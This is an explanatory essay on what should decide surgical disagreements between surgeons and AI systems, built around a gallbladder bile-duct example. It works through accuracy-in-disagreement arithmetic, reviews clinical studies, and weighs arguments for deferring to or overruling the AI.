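# When the surgeon and the AI disagree: who decides, and by what rule

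## What it means for a surgeon and an AI to disagree

Surgical AI is software that turns patient records, scans or live video into advice for surgeons. The advice may be the patient's chance of a serious complication, a proposed treatment, or a patch of colour on the surgeon's screen marking tissue to avoid. Each is an AI recommendation, meaning an output that favours one course of action. When the surgeon favours a different course, someone has to decide what happens to the patient, and ethicists have proposed several incompatible rules for who that should be.

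"Disagreement" is a slightly awkward word here. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use it for any situation in which the system's output diverges from the clinician's preferred course of action, and they add that the word does not make the software an agent with beliefs. This matters in practice because a surgeon who doubts a colleague can ask for reasons, while a system that marks a red patch on a monitor usually gives none.

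### Where AI advice enters surgery

As of autumn 2026, the closer an AI's output comes to the cut itself, the less established its use is.

Before an operation, surgeons mostly use AI to measure and plan. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) lists automated measurement, surgical planning and the overlay of earlier scans among the commonly used tools. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon Congdon interviewed, uses AI to measure more precisely and to bring information from those scans into the operation. Risk scores are also used at this stage. They estimate how likely a patient is to die or suffer a complication, based on facts such as age, blood results and other illnesses, so they are relevant to whether to operate at all. Hospitals used statistical calculators like these well before the current wave of AI.

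During the operation, navigation systems show the surgeon where things lie relative to the patient's scans. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised one for keyhole joint surgery. The system builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's anatomy and lays it over the live video. Simpler alerts have also reached the market. Medtronic's *A new era for surgery with real-time AI* (2026), a company announcement, describes an FDA-cleared alert that appears when an instrument leaves the camera's view during robotic surgery. Clearance allows a company to sell a product but is little indication of how many hospitals use it. Products can also be recalled after clearance, and Congdon mentions the recent recall of a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery.

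Software that interprets and colours living anatomy on surgical video is still mostly experimental. In June 2026 surgeons at St Mark's, a British bowel hospital, used Eureka, a system tested in Japan, to colour-code tissue during a bowel resection. This was its first use outside Japan, according to The Independent's *UK-first operation uses AI tool dubbed an ‘extra helping arm’* (2026). In August a London team removed a pituitary tumour while an AI analysed the live video to help them recognise critical anatomy. The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (2026) calls that treatment experimental, and Paone (2026), in *UK hospital touts ‘first use’ of AI to support neurosurgeon*, quotes the hospital's statement that it was part of a clinical trial. *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, a preprint, finds that few tools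 for use during surgery have moved beyond pilot testing. Basic vision is not fully solved either, as Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room* reports that people with no surgical expertise still far outperform AI at spotting surgical tools.

Surgical robots differ in how much they decide for themselves. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a surgeon's opinion column (Jacobs, 2026), sets out a scale of autonomy from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the robot operates without human supervision. At Level 1 the human keeps continuous control of the robot, at Level 2 hands it single tasks, at Level 3 chooses a strategy for it to carry out, and at Level 4 only supervises while the robot makes decisions. Robots that a surgeon steers are routine; Jacobs reports more than 12 million procedures for the da Vinci system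 alone. He also claims, without a citation, that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4. He probably means a gallbladder removal of July 2025. The American College of Surgeons reports that AI systems carried it out autonomously after training on 17 hours of video, and describes the surgery as "realistic". Jacobs mentions no patient, so it seems safer to treat the operation as a demonstration than as clinical practice.

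### The gallbladder example

Keyhole removal of the gallbladder, or laparoscopic cholecystectomy, is one of the most common operations in general surgery. The surgeon works through small cuts and watches a monitor. The gallbladder sits under the liver and stores bile. A short side branch, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To take the gallbladder out, the surgeon must close the cystic duct with clips and cut it without damaging the main duct.

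Suppose the surgeon has exposed a tubular structure, takes it for the cystic duct, and has the clip applier around it. The AI marks the area as unsafe on the monitor because the structure may be the main bile duct. The surgeon is convinced that it is not. The patient is stable and nothing is bleeding. Most of the argument in later sections returns to this example, the clip case.

Bile duct injury is rare but very serious. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of major injury at about 0.15–0.36% of operations, or 0.4–1.5% including milder injuries and leaks. Bile can escape into the abdomen and cause peritonitis or sepsis. The duct can scar and narrow, leading to repeated infections and further procedures, and the liver can suffer lasting damage. If the surgeon has cut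 through the main duct, the most common repair is to join the bile duct to a loop of bowel, a complex reconstruction that *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* distinguishes from the treatment of minor leaks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) cites a threefold increase in mortality at one year and an estimated cost of a billion dollars a year in the United States.

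Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 of these injuries in which a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97%, and poor technique explained very few. The surgeon typically mistakes the main duct for the cystic duct and then dissects competently on that basis. So a surgeon about to cause this injury will often feel just as sure as one about to clip the correct duct, which is the best reason for wanting an outside check. Because the injury is so rare, though, nearly all surgeons who feel sure are right.

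Surgeons already have their own check, called the critical view of safety. Before dividing anything, they clear the tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, free the lower third of the gallbladder from its bed, and confirm that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. They do not always achieve this view, and severe inflammation can make doing so unsafe or impossible.

AI tools for this operation try to recognise that view, label the anatomy or mark zones. Researchers at the University Health Network, a Toronto hospital group, are testing a system that projects green "go" and red "no-go" areas onto the monitor (UHN Foundation, *UHNITED to transform surgery using AI*). Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 had not got beyond offline or internal testing, six had shown that a system could run in a working operating room, and one had followed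 a system after deployment. None showed fewer bile duct injuries. Some early results are good. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, five trainees correctly answered 58% of questions about where to start cutting from plain video and 90% with the AI's markings, though the test used recordings.

The registry entry *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* lists a randomised trial in Toronto as recruiting. The trial will compare operations with and without AI. According to the summary on Syfrah, its primary objective is to determine whether AI improves surgeons' ability to achieve the critical view. Even if all 70 participants were patients, we would expect at most about 0.25 major injuries among them, so the trial can't show whether the AI prevents such injuries.

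Two variants of the example change how much time there is.

- **The planning variant.** It is two weeks earlier, and the patient, an elderly woman with heart disease and two painful gallstone attacks behind her, is sitting in the clinic. The surgeon wants to operate. An AI risk model puts her chance of a serious complication high and favours leaving the gallbladder in. There are days in which to run more tests, ask colleagues and talk to her.
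- **The bleeding variant.** A small artery tears during the dissection and blood starts to fill the view. The surgeon moves to clip the vessel, and the AI marks the spot as unsafe. There are seconds to react, and every one of them costs blood.

In the clip case, a few minutes' delay does very little harm. The bleeding variant is harder because delay is more dangerous and because active bleeding is among the conditions developers have tested least. Cosma and colleagues found the evidence strongest for visible anatomy in selected scenes and weakest for the unstable moments when a surgeon would most want help.

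### Why the two diverge

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response to a disagreement depends on where it comes from, and they name three sources.

The surgeon and the AI may be working from different evidence. In the clip case, the surgeon has pulled on the duct, seen it from several angles and read the earlier scans, whereas most current systems receive only the two-dimensional video. This case-specific knowledge can give the surgeon a large advantage, but it can also fail to help at all if a first impression shaped how the surgeon interpreted everything that followed. The sensible remedy for this kind of disagreement is to get more evidence, for instance by imaging the ducts before clipping anything.

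The surgeon and the AI may also disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently. Both may detect scar tissue around the duct but differ on how much it should count against going ahead. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a risk assessment always compares a risk with some baseline, and that without an objective baseline for acceptable risk such disagreements are inevitable. In an overlay, the warning threshold determines part of the weighting. A developer who wants to miss no main duct sets the threshold low, so the screen turns red more often. A surgeon who clips despite a red screen may be disputing the choice of threshold rather than the anatomy.

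The remaining source of disagreement is values. The woman in the planning variant might dread another attack more than the operation, or the reverse, and the same risk figure would support opposite decisions. More data would not settle such a disagreement. Pozzi and Jongsma write in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that medical decisions are rarely about facts alone.

Weight and values are hard to separate, as the central case in the 2026 paper shows. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, but it is small and in a small branch. A hypothetical AI, assumed to perform about as well as clinicians and to have been in use for over five years, recommends a full dose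 of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, prefers no drug and close monitoring. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, worried about blood thinners.

Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill as many as 30% of patients, but clots this small may not need treatment in someone who bleeds easily, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician. The AI's recommendation guards against the clot, while Dr Parker's guards against a haemorrhage. Both accept the diagnosis, so a better reading of the scan would not settle the disagreement. A short course of blood thinners would be a reasonable compromise, and Dr Parker might not have considered it without the AI's output. There may be no single correct answer against which to score the recommendation, which is why "accuracy" suits a diagnosis better than a treatment recommendation, as Pozzi and colleagues remark.

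The case is imperfect because at one point the paper has the AI compare this patient, who has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, with "overall healthy" patients who did best on the full dose. On that description, the AI is using the wrong comparison group and Dr Parker is right. The point still holds if we assume a better-matched group, but the example shows how easily an ordinary error can be mistaken for a deep difference in judgement.

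A surgeon and an AI can also disagree because the AI is simply wrong. Cosma and colleagues describe a model that matched the anatomical labels almost perfectly on images from its own dataset, then missed much of the anatomy on images from elsewhere. When software like that contradicts a surgeon, the disagreement offers no second perspective to learn from. The surgeon and the AI can also make the same error. If both take the main duct for the cystic duct, the surgeon will clip it with more confidence than before, so the absence of a warning on the screen does not show that the duct is safe to cut.

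In the clip case, unlike the embolism case, the surgeon and the AI disagree about a fact, whether the structure in the clip applier is the main bile duct, so one of them is wrong. Choosing what to do while nobody knows is a treatment decision like Dr Parker's, with several defensible options: dissect further, image the ducts, call a colleague, or abandon the standard operation and leave part of the gallbladder behind.

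### Three responses and the numbers behind them

Pozzi and colleagues sort the published proposals into three groups. Under deference, the surgeon adopts the AI's answer on the grounds that the AI is the more reliable source on that question. Under overruling, the surgeon keeps the final say and may act against the recommendation. Under the second-opinion approach, a surgeon who disagrees with the AI must consult another physician, as in the "rule of disagreement" that Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 for contested diagnoses. Pozzi and colleagues find all three inadequate as general policies and reject any standard protocol for every type of disagreement, which gives little help to a surgeon who must decide during an operation.

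Each of these proposals depends on some view of how reliable the AI is, which requires at least three quantities rather than a single accuracy figure. **Sensitivity** is the share of cases with the feature in question, here a dangerous duct, that the AI flags. **Specificity** is the share of cases without the feature that the AI leaves unflagged. The **base rate** is the share of all cases the AI examines that have the feature.

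A study in the review by Cosma and colleagues shows how far apart these can be. A detector looked for the main bile duct in 499 short video clips, recorded with the help of a fluorescent dye. The reviewers worked out the counts from the published percentages:

| | Detector reported the duct | Detector did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duct present | 465 | 3 | 468 |
| Duct absent | 25 | 6 | 31 |

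Sensitivity was 99.4% (465 out of 468), and specificity was 19.4% (6 out of 31). Overall accuracy was still 94.4% because the duct was present in 93.8% of the clips. A program that reported the duct every time would have been 93.8% accurate.

In the clip case, by contrast, the structure that a surgeon is about to clip is very rarely the main bile duct. The injury rate of a few in a thousand is a rough estimate of how often it is, though probably a low one, since surgeons catch some of their own misreadings before they cut. An alarm with the same error rate as this detector would go off in about four out of five operations in which nothing was wrong.

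## What an AI's accuracy says about one disputed case

Suppose a hospital has good evidence that the AI in the clip case answers correctly more often than its surgeons do. The AI's accuracy when it disagrees with a surgeon can still be far from its overall accuracy, because the overall figure covers every case, and in most cases the two agree. To judge whether the AI is probably right this time, the surgeon holding the clip applier needs to know how often it is right when they disagree.

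### The AI's record in disagreements

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a structure is safe to cut, and let the AI and the surgeon both answer it for the same long series of cases. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the surgeon's accuracy *s*, and the share of cases on which they disagree *d*. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two is right in every disagreement. Write *x* for the share of all cases in which only the AI is right and *y* for the share in which only the surgeon is right. Then:

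*x* + *y* = *d*

The AI's accuracy is *x* plus the share of cases that both get right. The surgeon's accuracy is *y* plus that same share. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases they both get right:

*x* − *y* = *a* − *s*

Adding the two equations gives *x* = (*d* + *a* − *s*)/2. Dividing by *d* gives the share of disagreements in which the AI is right:

**P(AI right given disagreement) = 1/2 + (*a* − *s*)/(2*d*)**

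If the surgeon and the AI are equally accurate, the AI is right in half of their disagreements. If the AI is more accurate by a given margin, it is right in a larger share of their disagreements when they disagree less often. The table gives three invented examples, each with figures per 1,000 cases. "Independent errors" means that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on cases the surgeon gets wrong than on other cases.

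| | AI 90%, surgeon 85%, independent errors | AI 90%, surgeon 85%, overlapping errors | AI 90%, surgeon 92%, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 825 | 828 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 75 | 72 |
| Only the surgeon right | 85 | 25 | 92 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 75 | 8 |
| Disagreements | 220 | 100 | 164 |
| AI right in disagreements | 61% | 75% | 44% |

In the first example, the AI is right 90% of the time overall but in only 61% of disputes. A surgeon who always deferred to the AI would be wrong in about two out of five disputes, but would still be better off on balance.

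The second example keeps both accuracies the same but lowers the disagreement rate from 22% of cases to 10%, and the AI is now right in 75% of disputes. Accuracies of 90% and 85% are compatible with any disagreement rate from 5% to 25%, so the AI could be right in anywhere from 60% to 100% of disputes. To find its own figure, a hospital has to record how often its surgeons and its software disagree. The overlap in errors that raises the AI's share here also makes agreement less reliable. When the surgeon and the AI agree in this example, they are wrong about one time in twelve, compared with about one time in fifty when their errors are independent.

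In the third example the surgeon is more accurate than the AI, and the AI is right in only 44% of disputes. Published comparisons usually report a group average, which doesn't tell us whether a particular surgeon is more accurate than the AI. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a comparison of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors. By the arithmetic above, the remaining doctors would do better to follow their own judgment. Berz, a legal scholar, argues that an AI's statistical superiority does not by itself oblige a doctor to defer to it.

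The formula requires the operating surgeon's accuracy on cases like this one, which hospitals will rarely have. At the rates of major bile duct injury given earlier, a surgeon who removes a hundred gallbladders a year would expect to cause one such injury roughly every three to seven years, and that is far too few injuries to estimate one surgeon's error rate.

With more than two possible answers, the more accurate party is still right more often in disputes, but both can be wrong.

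### Warnings and reassurances

The formula also treats two kinds of dispute as one, though their odds can be completely different. In one, the AI gives a warning and the surgeon sees no danger. In the other, the surgeon is worried and the AI gives no warning.

Here is another invented example. Suppose the anatomy is unsafe in 5% of cases. The AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The surgeon has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so misses more dangers but raises fewer false alarms. Their errors are independent once we know whether the anatomy is safe. Out of 20,000 cases, we would expect:

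| | Unsafe | Safe | Chance of real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see danger | 630 | 95 | 87% |
| AI warns, surgeon sees no danger | 270 | 1,805 | 13% |
| Surgeon sees danger, AI does not warn | 70 | 855 | 8% |
| Neither sees danger | 30 | 16,245 | 0.2% |

When the AI warns and the surgeon disagrees, the anatomy is unsafe in 13% of cases. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds of unsafe anatomy start at 1 to 19. The AI is nine times as likely to warn when the anatomy is unsafe as when it is safe (90% against 10%), so its warning raises the odds to 9 to 19. The surgeon is about a third as likely to judge the anatomy safe when it is unsafe as when it is safe (30% against 95%), so that judgment lowers the odds to about 2.8 to 19, or 13%.

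In this example, the AI is right in 37.5% of all disputes, exactly the share the formula gives when the AI is 90% accurate, the surgeon is 93.75% accurate, and they disagree in 15% of cases. But the AI is right in 13% of the disputes where it gives a warning and 92% of those where it gives none, so the overall figure doesn't describe either kind of dispute.

The warning is informative even though it is probably false. After the surgeon's all-clear, the chance of danger was 1.6%, and the warning raises it eightfold, to 13%. Whether that is high enough to justify stopping depends on the downsides of stopping, which the decision rule has to take into account.

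In the clip case, the starting risk is much lower than 5%. If the structure in the clip applier is the main bile duct in 0.5% of cases, then with the same AI and surgeon, the chance that the danger is real after a disputed warning is 1.4%. The independence assumption probably also makes the AI's warning look more reliable than it is. These systems learn from images that surgeons label, so an illusion that causes a surgeon to make a mistake may cause the software to make the same one. If the AI caught only half the dangers the surgeon missed, with as many false alarms as before, the 13% in the table would fall to about 8%.

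### Disagreements in 279 real operations

Figures from a hospital in Tel Aviv allow a similar calculation for real operations. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) examined 279 gallbladder removals recorded on video there. Software assessed from each video whether the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety. The study compared these assessments with the surgeons' written reports, and checked both against the majority opinion of three expert surgeons who watched every video.

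| Experts' verdict | AI: achieved | AI: not achieved | Report: achieved | Report: not achieved | Report: no statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved (207) | 144 | 63 | 199 | 2 | 6 |
| Not achieved (72) | 10 | 62 | 59 | 7 | 6 |

The AI and the reports each matched the experts in 206 operations, or 73.8%, but they tended to make opposite errors. The reports recorded a proper view in 59 of the 72 operations where the experts found none. The AI correctly found no proper view in 62 of those 72, but it also rejected 63 views that the experts accepted.

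In almost every dispute, therefore, the AI rejected a view claimed in the report. The published totals do not pair the two verdicts for each operation, but they imply that there were between 104 and 122 such disputes and that the AI was right in 44% to 52% of them. This is much higher than the 13% in the invented example, mainly because the view was often missing (in 26% of operations) and the reports hardly ever noted its absence.

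These disputes differ from the clip case in important ways. They set the software against a written report rather than the surgeon's judgement at the moment of cutting. Dayan and colleagues point out that surgeons often write the report afterwards, from templates that assume success and with possible lawsuits in mind. The software also applied a strict rule, and could reject a view if the surgeon did even a little more dissection after dividing the duct. A surgeon who never achieves the full view may still clip the correct duct.

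### What breaks the sums

All of these calculations assume that the error rates measured in a study also hold for the patient on the table, which might not be true for several reasons.

The patient may be unlike the ones the AI learned from. The Chicago Booth work on operating-room video illustrates this. In *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the instruments visible in 67,634 still frames from 66 operations performed through the nose at the base of the skull. An answer was correct only if it listed exactly the right instruments from 31 possibilities. On 13 operations set aside for testing, always guessing the most common combination scored 13.4%, and the best of 19 general-purpose models scored 14.5% without special training. After training on the other 53 operations, one general-purpose model reached 51.1%, and a specialised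 detector about a thousandth of its size reached 54.7%.

More training capacity didn't close the gap. In one experiment, a model got 98.6% of the training frames right but only 39.6% of the frames from new operations. One suction instrument appeared in 94 training frames and 497 test frames, and a trained model missed it every time.

Results were much better on gallbladder videos, which were more uniform and had only six instruments to tell apart. The two trained models scored 83.0% and 81.4%, while the best commercial model without special training, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 69.2%. Naming instruments is a different task from marking a bile duct, and models from early 2026 will soon be outdated. Still, a surgeon whose patient or equipment is unusual should not assume that a published accuracy applies.

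Accuracy can also drop within a familiar operation. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* is a study of 371 gallbladder videos from five hospitals, in which an AI identified the stage of the operation. The AI's accuracy fell from 92% in the simplest operations to 81% in the most complex. A system can have this kind of weakness despite a high overall score. Cosma and colleagues describe an outside test in which a go/no-go system had 92% overall accuracy but found only 52% of the area it should have marked as safe. They suggest that easy background pixels can dominate such a score.

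Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in ten patients of the 90%-accurate AI and the 85%-accurate surgeon has severe inflammation. The AI's 90% average could then combine 92% accuracy in ordinary cases with 72% in inflamed ones, while the surgeon is right 85% of the time in both. If their errors are independent, the AI is right in 67% of disputes about ordinary patients but only 31% of disputes about inflamed ones. Real surgeons also do worse when there is inflammation, so the surgeon's advantage in those disputes may be smaller or absent. A hospital can only find out by measuring the accuracy of both the AI and its surgeons in the same group of patients.

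The planning variant raises a different problem, because a risk score is rarely right or wrong about one patient. If the AI gives the elderly woman a 20% chance of a serious complication and she recovers well, her recovery doesn't refute the score. A hospital can check whether the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 20 in every 100 patients with that score have a complication. A score can rank patients in the right order and still be badly calibrated, for example if every figure is twice as high as it should be.

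*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided predictions, covering 33,657 patients. In all nine studies that asked surgeons to predict deaths around the time of surgery, at least one scoring tool ranked the patients by risk better than the surgeons did. The usual measure of ranking is the C-statistic, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. In one study, four surgeons read summaries of 150 patients and scored 0.84, while a machine-learning tool called POTTER scored 0.88. The margins of error overlapped, so the difference in ranking may not be real. The difference in calibration was much larger. The surgeons' average prediction was 2.19 times the true death rate, while POTTER's was 0.98 times.

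Tools can be badly calibrated too. In a study of 30 written cases, a calculator called SURPAS ranked patients almost perfectly, at 0.98, but overstated the death rate by 72%, while the surgeons understated it by about a third. So when a score and a surgeon differ over the woman in the clinic, it helps to know whether that score overstates risk at that hospital. Yang and colleagues also found that tools combining the surgeon's estimate with a score predicted best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks, and that choosing only one would lose some of it.

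Finally, the right answer in surgical video is usually an expert's opinion. The three experts in Tel Aviv were unanimous in only 74.9% of operations, so a two-to-one vote decided the answer in the other quarter. When the standard is the operating surgeons' own judgment, every disagreement counts as an AI error by definition. Cosma and colleagues describe a live test that used this standard in 40 planned operations. The AI identified 33 of the 34 critical views that surgeons reported as achieved, and all six that they reported as not achieved, which gives 97% sensitivity and 100% specificity. But six negative cases are very few. A system that was right only 61% of the time would still get all six right about one time in twenty.

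Actual injuries are a better standard, but they are rare. The same review describes an analysis of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Surgeons in the injury group worked outside the AI's "go" zone more often. But the movements that caused the injuries were spread across no-go, go and unmarked areas, so in some cases the software would have given no warning before the injury.

### Comparisons with experienced surgeons

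Few studies compare surgical AI directly with experienced surgeons, and those that do mostly test recognition, which is only part of a decision to cut.

In *Surgeons versus computer vision*, Mezzina, De Backer and colleagues (2025) showed 100 volunteers, from medical students to consultant urologists, 17 still frames and 17 ten-second clips from a robotic operation to remove part of a kidney. The volunteers chose which of 15 stages each frame or clip showed. Consultants were right on 41% of the frames and 53% of the clips. AI models trained on recordings of the same operation scored 55% on single frames and 59% with ten seconds of video.

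The paper calls these results comparable, although the AI led by 14 points on single frames. The comparison was not quite fair to the surgeons. The AI was trained on more than a hundred labelled recordings, while the volunteers received a written description of the stages. The questions the volunteers answered also covered every stage, including the short ones they found hard, whereas the AI's scores appear to come from whole recordings, in which long stages count for more. With accuracies this low and 15 options to choose from, a surgeon and an AI could easily disagree and both be wrong.

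The results on confidence are more relevant to the clip case. Consultants were the most confident group, but they and the trainees were both right on 53% of the clips. Mezzina and colleagues found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy within each group. Naming stages from short clips is an artificial task, and surgeons may judge their own certainty better while operating. But the study doesn't support the idea that a surgeon who feels sure is more likely to be right.

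How the AI's accuracy compares with the surgeon's also depends on the surgeon's specialty. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, describes a system that outlines the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls the vocal cords, during removal of the oesophagus. The system did about as well as specialist oesophageal surgeons and better than general gastrointestinal surgeons. By the formula, its output should carry more weight in a dispute with a generalist than with a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence in Esophagectomy*, a systematic review of the same operation, also finds AI comparable to experts in selected tasks. It adds that "real-time" in these studies mostly means the software can keep up with the video, and does not imply that surgeons used it during live operations.

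The gallbladder navigation pilot instead tested whether trainees do better with an AI's help. Ten trainees, most of whom had already done dozens of these operations, each judged five cases from plain video and five with the AI's markings. The researchers swapped the cases between two groups so that each case appeared both ways. With the markings, the trainees' choice of where to cut improved from 58% to 90%, and their recognition of the gallbladder's surface improved from 70% to 92%. The discussion section of the pilot's paper, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, gives different figures for the two tasks, 64% and 62% without the AI and 90% and 88% with it. Both sets show a large improvement, but its exact size is uncertain. The pilot also excluded cases with moderate or severe inflammation, and a single expert set the reference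 answers.

Even a precise figure would not settle the question about disputes. The 32-point improvement is the number of mistakes the AI's markings prevented per hundred answers, minus the number of correct answers they made wrong. It could come from 32 prevented and none made wrong, or from 37 prevented and five made wrong. The pilot also did not compare the AI's own answers with those of experienced surgeons.

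An experiment in the review by Cosma and colleagues comes closer to measuring an AI's accuracy in disagreements. When surgeons interpreting recorded operations saw an AI's anatomical overlay, they changed 26.9% of their answers, and assessors judged 70% of the changed answers to be safer. About 19 of every 100 answers therefore became safer, and about eight changed without becoming safer. The 70% is still not the AI's accuracy in disagreements, because it leaves out every case in which a surgeon disagreed with the overlay and kept the original answer.

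## The case for deferring to the AI

If an AI is right in most of its disputes with a surgeon, a surgeon who always gives way will make fewer mistakes than one who never does. The argument for deference turns this observation into an obligation. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. A surgeon should believe whatever the best available evidence supports.
2. On some questions, the AI's output is the best available evidence.
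3. On those questions, the AI's answer should replace the surgeon's own estimate, and not merely be added to it.
4. What the surgeon should believe settles what the surgeon should do.

On those questions, therefore, the surgeon should do what the AI recommends.

Neither of the two papers that Pozzi and colleagues treat as the main statements of the case for deference goes as far as concluding that clinicians must defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, come closest. They argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion because the specialist knows more, errs less and predicts better. If an AI outperformed the specialist in the same ways, the specialist would have the same reason to adopt the AI's answer. But they are discussing future systems that they assume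 to be superior, and they advise skepticism about early reports on real ones. The obligation to defer also holds only if everything else is equal.

Most of Bjerring and Busch's paper is about one way in which everything else may not be equal, which is that nobody may be able to explain the AI's advice. Their hypothetical patient, Mary, learns that a neural network puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. The network combined hundreds of variables in a way nobody can explain, so her doctor can't tell her why her risk is so high. If the network then ranks removal of both breasts far above the treatment she prefers, nobody can tell her why her choice is predicted to do worse. Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor who follows a superior but opaque AI will fail to support the informed, shared decisions that patient-centred medicine requires. They don't say whether the obligation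 to follow the AI or the obligation to support such decisions should give way.

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses of a patient's skin disease, each fairly confidently. They call deferring to the algorithm "a reasonable choice", since several experts' opinions probably went into training and validating it. But they think this applies especially to novices. They also hold that a decision to defer lacks proper support, because the dermatologist has no good way to assess an opaque and often overconfident algorithm. Grote (2021), in *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, calls it unproductive to see doctor and algorithm as competitors.

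The premise that a surgeon should believe what the best evidence supports is hard to dispute, as long as "best evidence" means all the relevant evidence, including whatever the surgeon has noticed. The other three premises are more doubtful.

### Formulas and clinical judgement

The evidence that a mechanical procedure can outperform an expert is much older than modern AI. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces it to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each parolee, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

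The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the human judges. Grove later searched for every study in English that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour, and found 136. The formula was more accurate in 64 of them, the two were about equal in another 64, and the humans were more accurate in eight. Grove counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least roughly as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The formula never had more information than the humans, and in most studies it had less. The humans' experience and professional training made little difference.

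*Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes on the full analysis that Grove and colleagues published in 2000, gives nearly the same totals (63, 65 and 8). It adds that the formula's lead was larger in studies where the clinicians had interviewed the person, which counts against the view that meeting the patient always improves a prediction.

These findings support deference on some surgical questions, but with caution. Almost half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl suggest counting ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper, but an operation needs a surgeon with or without an AI, so a tie gives the surgeon no reason to defer. Grove and Meehl also excluded some comparisons in which the humans could decline to make a prediction and the formula could not. This was fair as a test of accuracy, but a surgeon in the clip case can put off answering and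 dissect further.

Other reviews found a smaller advantage or none. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate. For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that formal rules were rarely superior to clinical judgement. No rule in its comparisons both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients of the disease. Usually a rule did better on one measure and worse on the other, which looks more like a different threshold for flagging disease than greater skill.

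The older research is also mostly about combining facts that someone has already collected. Software that marks a bile duct must first extract the facts from moving images, and a smeared lens or unfamiliar anatomy can make that step fail. The research therefore applies most directly to risk scores and only indirectly to danger zones.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should ignore a good formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he broke his leg this morning should predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one is nearly decisive and easy to verify.

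People who are free to depart from a formula tend to see too many cases as exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that clinicians who override a formula at will introduce more errors than they correct. In one experiment they describe, clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases, and clinicians working without it were right in about 60%. When clinicians saw the rule's answer and could overrule it, the inexperienced ones reached 68% and the experienced ones 75%, so both groups would have done better by following the rule every time.

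False exceptions can quickly cancel out the benefit of real ones. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of ordinary cases, and a run of 1,000 cases also includes ten "broken leg" exceptions, in which the AI is always wrong and the surgeon can tell. A surgeon who departs from the AI in only those ten cases prevents ten errors. A surgeon who also departs from it in 40 ordinary cases, chosen no better than at random, corrects four more errors but introduces 36, and so ends up with 22 more errors than one who always followed the AI. With these invented figures, ten real exceptions offset at most 12 false ones.

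Surgeons may be better than this at recognising exceptions, since what they see and feel during an operation is often more informative than an interview or a test score. But the example suggests that a fact should justify an exception only if the surgeon can name it, the AI has not received it, and it is strong enough to settle the question almost by itself.

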